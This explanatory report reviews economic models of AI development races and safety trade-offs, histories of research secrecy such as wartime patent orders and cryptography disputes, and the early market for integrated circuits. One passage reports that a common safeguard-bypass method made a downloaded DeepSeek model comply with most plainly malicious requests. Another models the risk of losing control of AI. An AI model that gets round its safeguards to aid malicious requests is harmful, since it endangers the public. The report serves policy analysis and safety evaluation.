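Competitors can reduce hostility by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to give part of its gains to good causes. Suppose A and B each pledge half, and value donated money at 60% of what it would be worth to them if they won and kept it. Losing now hurts less, so hostility, e, effectively falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. A's safety rises to 0.96, and the probability of a disaster drops from 40% to 4%. This only works if each team believes the other would keep its promise after winning.

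Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, since no team can gain more than 1 point by abandoning safety. With µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of a disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
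|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, partly because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. But they can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

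### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

In the table, risk rises as the teams learn more. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the two best teams may discover they are nearly level, and the leader then has to give up almost all its safety to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing can't react to a close rival. The difference between the last two columns is less reliable and can reverse when hostility is low and risk-taking matters more than skill.

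The result also depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption in a model of states racing for a dangerous military technology. They find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may cut more corners when they learn they are close. In a 2022 version of this work, summarised by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, revealing capabilities lowers the risk unless the rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

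Openness looks even better when competitors can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up. Either outcome is possible at intermediate levels of danger. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

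Whether rivals should know each other's progress depends on the kind of contest. Knowing that the rival is close can be dangerous when each side makes one irreversible choice. In a long contest, the same knowledge lets each side punish cheating, which gives both a reason not to cheat.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter racing, because the catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff and so cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh probably stems from different assumptions about what a competitor can achieve by waiting. Waiting doesn't make anyone safer if a rival will soon deploy something just as dangerous, but if a pause by the leader lowers the danger for both, a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to pause.

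### When does cheaper compute make AI safer?

Governments often support a priority programme by making its inputs cheaper. Jensen and colleagues examine what this does to safety. Developers in their model buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Two equations turn compute into results:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

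safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding one. A and B are productivity factors, and α and β determine how quickly results improve with more compute. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe.

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues find that when all developers are alike, cheaper compute raises safety only if θ is less than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, this threshold is θ = 1. Doubling compute would then improve the odds of avoiding a disaster by 19% at θ = 0.5 and worsen them by 16% at θ = 1.5. When θ is above the threshold, cheaper compute helps speed more than safety, so a higher price would make the race safer. Nobody has measured θ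 for advanced AI, although Jensen and colleagues think a significant conflict between safety and performance is more likely.

The effect of subsidising just one developer depends on the size of the subsidy. Unless θ is quite low, a small subsidy can reduce safety for much the same reason as cheaper compute in general. A very large one brings the probability of a safe outcome close to 100%, because rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. These results assume the prize has a fixed value. A developer that also wanted the most powerful system possible, or wanted it sooner, might spend the extra compute on those goals instead.

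In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, it was safer to subsidise the developer less worried about a disaster, since its more cautious rival would not cut safety as much in response. If the cautious developer gets the subsidy instead, its rival falls further behind and may cut corners to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for the lost safety.

They could not prove most of these claims algebraically, so they solved the model on a computer for many sets of values and kept the claims that held in every case they tried. Other values could produce exceptions.

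### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of firms affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

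In Jensen and colleagues' model, extra speed raises a firm's chance of winning by a larger proportion when the race is more crowded. If one of two equal firms raises its performance by 10%, its chance of winning goes from 50% to 52.4%, a relative increase of about 5%. If one of five equal firms does the same, its chance goes from 20% to 21.6%, a relative increase of about 8%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

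In the article's model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that restricts compute could therefore do harm in an industry with only a few firms. A firm could slow everyone down by credibly committing to go more slowly, and a government could do so by running its own project that put safety first. In the model, rivals respond to either by becoming more cautious.

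### Compute for research, safety and customers

These models divide resources only between speed and safety, and leave out civilian users who might lose out. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes them by modelling a single AI laboratory that initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate coding and ends with one that outperforms the best human experts. With the starting split, this period lasts 18 months.

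Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at this pace:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the laboratory's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ(F) is that research's productivity, which grows tenfold over the period because better models help build their successors. The exponent ε is 0.5, so halving x cuts the pace at any moment to about 71% of what it would have been. The laboratory would then finish in 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because total compute keeps growing.

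A second equation gives the hazard, the monthly chance of losing control of AI for good if that has not happened already:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces all later danger. The h term is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up each month. The k term is the danger of training a more capable one. Slower development adds months of exposure but gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because Gan assumes half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute.

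A regulator chooses the split that makes a catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the laboratory.

### Who should give up compute for safety?

If the laboratory takes compute for safety research from its customers, they get less service for a while but the laboratory finishes on time. If it takes the compute from capability research instead, customers keep their present service but wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more compute, since the laboratory no longer needs capability research once it finishes. Which source is better therefore depends on how much customers would gain from an early finish.

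Gan compares the two sources at a point where safety research already has 14.8% of compute and customers have 35.2%. Taking a little more from capability research removes 25% more hazard than taking the same amount from customers, because it also buys time. But the cost to customers can be much higher:

| Share of compute customers can use after the finish | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if customers give up compute | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if capability research does | Cheaper source |
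|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5% after the finish. This threshold depends heavily on the starting split. If capability research began with more than 64% of compute, it would be the better source however much customers could use later. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that includes free users and internal use, so the share for research may be below 64%. The regulator's generosity also matters, because the more service customers have already given up, the more another cut hurts them and the stronger the case for slowing research.

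### From 75% to 51%

With the starting split, the model's probability of a catastrophe is 75%. If customers give up a constant share of compute, so that safety research gets 14.8% throughout, the probability falls to about 58%. It falls further, to 51%, if safety research starts with more than a third of compute and its share gradually returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Doing safety research early protects against more of the danger, and customers lose less because they give up compute while the models are still relatively weak.

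These percentages come from assumed inputs and aren't forecasts. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project judged the probability to be 75% in a worked example. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that an initial 12-month pause would cut the probability to 40%, and therefore assumes that safety research is quite effective. If the starting probability is 25%, the same kind of plan reduces it to 14%.

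Gan also considers a regulator who has to choose a constant split before knowing how well safety research works. Not knowing this does little harm in most of the cases Gan tried. It matters more if safety research also makes models more capable, because the regulator then can't tell in advance how much will be lost under a given split.

### The cost of competition

A companion paper, Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing laboratories in the same takeoff period. They finish in 18 months when they race and would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The probability of a catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the rule. The gap depends partly on how Gan set up the race, adjusting the laboratories' response to the commercial prize until each chose to devote half its compute to capability research. This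 makes the 18 months an input to the model, so only the 69 months is a result.

A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Devoting more compute to safety is also a poor substitute for slowing down. If every laboratory had to devote 25% of its compute to safety, the probability of a catastrophe would still be 53.6%. Gan also expects the White House accord not to slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop.

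### An experiment on falling behind

Real people may not calculate as carefully as the competitors in these models. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a race in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Against a safe rival, a safe choice earned 1 unit of game money and an unsafe one earned 2.4. Against an unsafe rival, a safe choice earned 0.6 and an unsafe one earned 2. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

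Unsafe choices carried a risk of a setback, which could wipe out the earnings of a player who won or tied. The risk was highest for a player who never chose safe development, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each, while two who never did could expect about 7 each. Unsafe choices were still common in every group.

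Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. The 10% group, which was added later, differed somewhat from the other two. According to one caption, play was less safe at the higher risks, but the regressions and most of the text suggest it was safer.

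They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. Players' odds of making an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if their rival had made one in the previous round. In a separate analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, this link was weaker and not quite statistically significant.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had been safe in the previous round, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe, perhaps because unsafe choices had put them ahead.

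These patterns were not among the original predictions, so they should be tested again with new players. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one competitor's carelessness could ruin everyone.

### From laboratories to states

Most of these models are about firms or a single laboratory, but a state has military and civilian users who need the same compute and specialists. It may also both run and regulate the priority programme.

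The dangers of hostility and a close race seem to carry over to races between states. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing is most tempting when the states are nearly level. If they fear a loss of control enough, both pause out of self-interest. With somewhat less fear, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other state races to catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when hostility is moderate or the trailing state is not very capable, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh also think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. But these models all treat a state or firm as a single decision-maker, so they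 don't show what civilian users lose.

Having fewer competitors would less clearly help. A government could merge its laboratories into one national programme, but doing so might also turn a commercial race into a more hostile one between states. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ = 2 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster is 45% for five teams with hostility of 0.5 and 42% for two teams with hostility of 1, so the merger would reduce the risk only slightly. Sharing the prize would also be harder, because no court could make a state hand over half the benefits of a military lead.

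Jensen and colleagues' condition for how cheaper compute affects safety concerns the technology, so it should apply to a ministry as well as to a company. Their very large subsidy is harder to apply to states, because it works by making rivals unable to compete, and a rival state can subsidise its own programme in return. Both sides would then have cheaper compute, and the effect on safety would again depend on θ.

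Gan's model of a single laboratory comes closest to a state's choice, if its customers stand for civilian users of compute. But a secret military programme might keep its compute after finishing, and its best models might never reach civilians, in which case civilians would gain little from an early finish. By Gan's reasoning, slowing the programme to make it safer would then usually harm civilians less than taking more of their compute. The government would still have military reasons to hurry, which the model represents only by limiting the delay to 12 months. Gan also assumes that a regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute and enforce the split. The Atomic Energy Commission's regulators had no such power over reactor research, and a classified programme would be even harder to check.

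The case for doing safety research early probably holds whoever owns the laboratory, since early knowledge protects against later danger. But Gan's best plan begins by giving safety research about seven times its usual share of compute. A laboratory can reassign chips quickly, but it can't find seven times as many safety researchers at short notice. A state following this plan would have to start training and recruiting researchers years before the takeoff period began.

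## How does open publication change the effects?

A security-priority programme takes people and equipment from civilian research whether or not it publishes, but publication affects what civilian researchers get back and how soon. If a military laboratory hires 50 physicists for three years and publishes as it goes, other physicists can build on its methods within months. If it keeps its work secret, they may spend years rediscovering those methods.

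Rivals can read published papers, which is the usual argument for secrecy. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, who had tested impure graphite, relied on scarce heavy water instead, although historians disagree about how much this delayed them. But secrecy can also help a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. If a rival catches up, the state may respond by enlarging its priority programme and taking more people from civilian research.

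Publication also lets outsiders find errors and dangers. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its failed cooling tests quiet in 1971, and utilities went on ordering reactors without knowing about the failures. Civilian researchers save time if someone corrects a result before they build on it. But an outsider who finds a danger may exploit it.

Scientists like to publish, so open programmes recruit more easily. The economist Scott Stern compared job offers to biologists in a 2004 study and found that employers who let them publish paid about 25% less. At that rate, a job that pays $150,000 with publication would need to pay $200,000 without it, and a secret programme with 1,000 scientists would spend an extra $50 million a year. Openness can therefore make a civilian laboratory's staff shortage worse at first, since an open programme can hire more people with the same budget. Those people will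 find it easier to return to civilian work later, because they'll have published papers from their time in the programme.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

The best measurements of the harm secrecy does come from patents. An inventor normally gets a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office withhold patents and order inventors to keep their inventions secret, with penalties that soon included two years in prison. Gross (2022) studied the results in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*.

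The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, on roughly one in 25 applications. Examiners sent anything related to defence to reviewers from four agencies. One agency could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it, and the inventor could not appeal. The orders covered radar and cryptography, but also synthetic rubber and fuel production, which had obvious civilian uses. Between 1942 and 1944 the office sealed more than a quarter of the patents in computing and communications.

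The reviewers picked the more important inventions to keep secret, so comparing secret patents with others would be misleading. Later patents cited the secret ones over 1.5 times as often as typical patents from the same year and field. Gross instead compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. The government cancelled nearly all the remaining secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy did lasting harm, the inventions from 1940 should have done worse, compared with other patents of their own year and field, than the inventions from 1945.

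As a further check, Gross examined 13,131 patents that the reviewers had considered but left public. These should show the same pattern if the inventions' importance, or the review itself, explained the result.

Among firms that did not work for OSRD, the wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after these adjustments. Patents that reviewers left public showed no such pattern. The gap came mostly from inventions that followed three or four years later, and then it faded. A generation of inventions that would have built on the secret ideas therefore seems to be missing, although the ideas themselves were not lost for good.

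Gross found no such effect for OSRD's own contractors. They could get permission to share secret inventions, particularly with military suppliers, so they may have kept learning from one another while other firms could not. This matters for civilian research because it suggests that secrecy mainly harmed people outside the priority programme.

Firms with a high share of secret patents were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms without OSRD contracts. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks many did less research, because large firms, which could have switched to trade secrets more easily, reacted less.

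Some products also reached customers late. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

The orders kept the inventions out of print. New words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents from 1945, when the orders ended. This doesn't show that the orders kept the inventions from rivals, because spies could have learned about them without published sources. Another limitation is that the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so Gross couldn't use them to count the earliest follow-on inventions. A separate test using the new words gave similar results.

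### Secrecy orders today

Under a 1951 law, a secrecy order lasts a year, the agency that requested it can renew it, and the inventor can appeal. Gross cites a count of 1,171 new orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015. That is about 106 a year, or one in 5,000 applications, so orders are now some 200 times rarer than during the war. Many more are in force because agencies keep renewing old ones. The total was around 6,000 in the early 2020s, according to Patent Office figures that the Federation of American Scientists publishes.

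### The 1985 rule on fundamental research

Most university research never becomes a patent application. The main American policy on whether scientists can publish it is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. Defence officials had worried that the Soviet Union was learning military technology from American universities. In August 1982 they made scientists withdraw about 100 unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported soon afterwards that universities accounted for very little of the leakage.

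The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. An agency can restrict how researchers carry out or report such work only by classifying it, unless a statute allows other restrictions. The definition excludes companies' proprietary research, as well as industrial development, design and production.

This helps civilian researchers whose work is close to a priority programme, because officials can't easily put a whole field under partial secrecy. But it protects only a small part of defence research, because most of the Pentagon's research account goes to development, and some of the basic and applied research is classified or proprietary.

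The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001, as did the Pentagon in 2010, but other rules have narrowed it in practice. Some agencies have written clauses into unclassified contracts that let them approve papers or exclude foreign staff. Export-control law exempts published results, but not all the equipment and software used to produce them, so a university may need a licence before a foreign student can use some machines.

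Since 2021 the government has also added research security rules, mostly about foreign ties. Scientists must disclose foreign funding and appointments, and universities with large federal grants must run security programmes. A 2022 law bars people in certain foreign talent schemes from federal research awards. The Pentagon checks fundamental research proposals for risky foreign links. In April 2025 NIH closed its restricted-access databases to institutions in China, Russia and several other countries.

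These rules limit who can work on research, with which data and with which colleagues, but none of them forbids publishing a finished paper. The economist Ruixue Jia and colleagues found that after NIH began investigating links with China in 2018, American life scientists who had Chinese collaborators became less productive than similar scientists with collaborators elsewhere. Some of the rules may have prevented theft, but thefts that didn't happen are hard to count, so it's difficult to say whether the rules did more good than harm.

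### Cryptography in the 1970s

There have been two disputes over open publication in cryptography, the mathematics of codes. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had the subject almost to itself. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, the first widely used system of this kind.

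In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing cryptography research might break arms-export law. The cryptographer Martin Hellman presented two students' papers at a conference that autumn to spare the students the legal risk. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two civilian inventions, one of them a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. It lifted both orders within months, after a public outcry.

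The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought legal authority to review papers before publication. In 1981, a group of academics and NSA representatives recommended a voluntary system in which authors could send the agency their papers and it could request changes but not require them. Davida dissented, arguing that even a voluntary system would restrain research. The agency asked for few changes, and the arrangement faded.

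British government mathematicians invented public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, but their employer kept the work secret until 1997 and it had almost no civilian use. American researchers later invented much the same methods and published them, and their versions became the basis of secure payments on the internet.

The British secret stayed exclusive for only a few years, but others have lasted longer. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Outsiders did not publish it until about 1990.

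### The pause of 2026

This time AI companies are doing the research, and Anthropic has begun by publishing it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, reports that the company's model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. HAWK was meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break many present codes. The attack made the smallest version about 67 million times easier to break, and HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day, as ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports. No system in use was at risk. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better because people are still choosing the new codes.

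On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, on the lattice mathematics behind some of the new standards. It had first shown them privately to several cryptographers, whose review group found that an attack based on them would need more computation than known attacks. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) treats that review as the most important part of the episode, because a correct proof doesn't settle what it means for security.

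Other discoveries remain secret. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards, which they plan to adopt in their own systems by mid-2027, several years early.

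By then the New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes the request as limiting the work to small teams that coordinate with the agency. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) summarises a later Reuters story, based on two anonymous sources. Google had paused too, and the NSA was considering these rules:

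- security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography research
- limits on the ability of commercial models to find weaknesses in codes
- a first look for the agency at any significant code-breaking result

It is unclear whether these will become formal requirements or how much work has stopped. The joint statement did not mention a pause. The news agency AFP interpreted it as a sign that the companies were still running tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

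In 1981 the academics published their recommendations, and Davida could publish a dissent. In 2026 nobody has published the terms of the request, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA's position is also stronger in one way, because it can now slow much of the most advanced work by asking three companies. In the 1970s it faced professors who needed little more than paper and a computer.

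Civilians who depend on the old codes have to guess how much time they have. Officials and companies repeated on 3 December that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Reuters. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to base decisions on "whisper networks". A timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* shows that rumours had been spreading for a week before the official warning, and some turned out to be false.

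### Would secrecy buy enough time?

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose an attack on codes in use, but objects to slowing the research itself. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that codes earn trust by surviving attacks, and that no government can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside its borders or a few laboratories. The companies cite this argument in their statement. It is a stronger argument for what they say they are doing, which is to keep testing and withhold the methods, than for a pause.

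The effect of publication depends mainly on how long the method would otherwise stay secret. Suppose it takes eight months to replace a weak code, and attackers could use a published method after one month. Publication would leave users exposed for seven months. If the method is kept secret and rivals have a 5% chance of finding it each month, the expected exposure is about 1.3 months. If their chance is 30% a month, it is about 4.9 months. Publication might also frighten everyone into replacing the code in five months, which would cut the exposure to four. In that case, secrecy is much better against slow rivals and slightly worse against fast ones. Two companies have found weaknesses separately, which suggests that rivals may be fast.

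The example leaves out old messages. An attacker who has recorded encrypted traffic can still read it after everyone has changed codes, so publishing a method may do some harm even years later.

### AI papers and downloadable models

NSDD-189 barely affects the AI companies, because it covers federally funded research and their research is mostly private and proprietary. They decide what to publish, and some have become more cautious. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically valuable papers by six months.

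A company can publish a paper about its model, or it can also release the weights, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download, run and change it. This is very useful to a university laboratory that has lost compute or staff to a priority programme, because it could never afford to train such a model itself. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, developers posted more than 500 modified versions within about a week. They still needed chips to run them, so open weights reduce a shortage of compute but don't end it.

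Rival armed forces can also download an openly published model. In 2024 Chinese researchers with military links described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on an old version of Meta's Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce that in China. A company also can't recall a model after people have copied it.

Openness also helps governments inspect a rival's work. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run on its own servers. When the center used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one of the models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center could not have tested a secret Chinese model this way. Such tests help outsiders only if governments publish the results, and The Decoder's *Political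 pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an American exercise whose results never appeared.

The cryptographic scheme HAWK is the best recent evidence for openness. Its designers were experts, and other cryptographers had examined it for years, yet it had a serious flaw that might have reached real products. Publishing the flaw prevented that within a day. A secret programme might have found the same flaw and kept it for spying, leaving civilians to adopt a weak scheme.

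The best evidence for restriction comes from the unpublished weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found while testing unreleased models. If those models had been downloadable, anyone with enough chips could have searched for the same weaknesses, and the companies could not have added safeguards afterwards. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version was less capable than OpenAI's best closed model of the time, so the company judged the release safe. This reasoning depends on the model being fairly weak, and it would be much harder to apply to one that can break codes.

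These two pieces of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns a paper and the other model weights. Anthropic published the attack on HAWK but not the weights of the model that found it. A government could likewise let a priority programme publish its methods and safety tests while keeping the weights of its strongest models secret. Civilian researchers would learn from the papers and could check much of the work, but they would still depend on the programme for access to those models.

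## How do commercial markets change the effects?

A state may pay for a technology early and find, a few years later, that civilian customers buy far more of it than the armed forces do. This happened with the integrated circuit, which combines transistors and other components on one small piece of semiconductor. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper on the American chip industry, gives these sales figures:

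| Year | Total sales, $ million | Sales to the US government, $ million | Sales to others, $ million | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government's share fell to just over a third in six years, even though its purchases grew almost thirtyfold. The military's share was smaller, because the government figures include NASA and other civilian agencies. Those for 1962 to 1964 are estimates.

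### How an early buyer creates a market

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit in 1958. The company paid for the work itself, but it knew that the military wanted smaller electronics. The army, navy and air force were running their own programmes to shrink electronics, but none of these produced the integrated circuit.

Private customers were sceptical at first. IBM, the biggest private customer of every major chip maker, decided not to use integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. Two government decisions started large-scale production. In 1962 NASA chose the circuits for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and soon afterwards the air force chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computer used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, so NASA spent at most $6 million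 on them.

These orders made later circuits cheaper. Mowery's *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* cites an estimate that costs fell by 20 to 30% each time the total number of devices ever made doubled. At 25%, a circuit that cost $30 to make would cost about $5 after six doublings. That drop might well attract computer makers that would never have bought circuits at the original price.

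The military also spread knowledge of how to make the circuits. It required a second company to be able to make each circuit in case the first had production problems, so firms had to share designs and methods with competitors. It also bought from newcomers. In 1959, new firms received only 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63% of the industry's sales. Mowery concludes that military orders shaped the industry at least as much as research money did.

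In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce, a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, wrote that an initial $2 million of government money led to about $100 million of research spending. Noyce had a commercial interest in the subject because he ran a company division that sold chips. Firms hoping for missile contracts would probably have spent some of that money anyway. The case is still a good example of crowding in, because the firms had several years to build factories and train staff.

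It's harder to say how much civilians gained overall. Slomovic also considers the view that the industry would have appeared without government help, perhaps a few years later, because telephone exchanges and large computers needed something like these circuits. A delay of a few years could decide a missile race but would matter much less to a bank that wanted a better computer.

By 1978 governments were buying only about 10% of integrated circuits, and chip makers had become less willing to supply the military. Military chips had to survive extreme temperatures and radiation, and suppliers had to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. In 1979 the Pentagon started a programme to develop faster chips for its own use, and the programme's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because they feared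 that security rules would stop them from selling the results commercially.

### Company spending in 2026

In AI, the state is a small customer by comparison. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for the year. That is about five times the Pentagon's research account and more than ten times the combined 2026 budgets of the NIH, the NSF, the Energy Department's science office and NASA science.

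This capital spending determines who gets the chips, but it is not the same as research spending. Most of it goes to data centres and equipment, which companies use to serve customers as well as to develop new models, and some of it has nothing to do with AI.

There seems to be no published total for federal AI research in 2026. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) mentions two of the larger items. In March the Energy Department invited proposals for $293 million of AI research under the Genesis Mission. In September the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a national AI resource for researchers. The four companies plan to spend about $84 million an hour, so in three and a half hours they would spend as much as the Energy Department's $293 million. Even if the NSF devoted its whole budget to AI, the total would be about 1% of what the companies plan to spend.

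### Has crowding out changed direction?

During the Second World War, the government took scientists and equipment from civilian laboratories. Some people now argue that the reverse is happening, and that companies are pricing universities and public agencies out of chips and staff.

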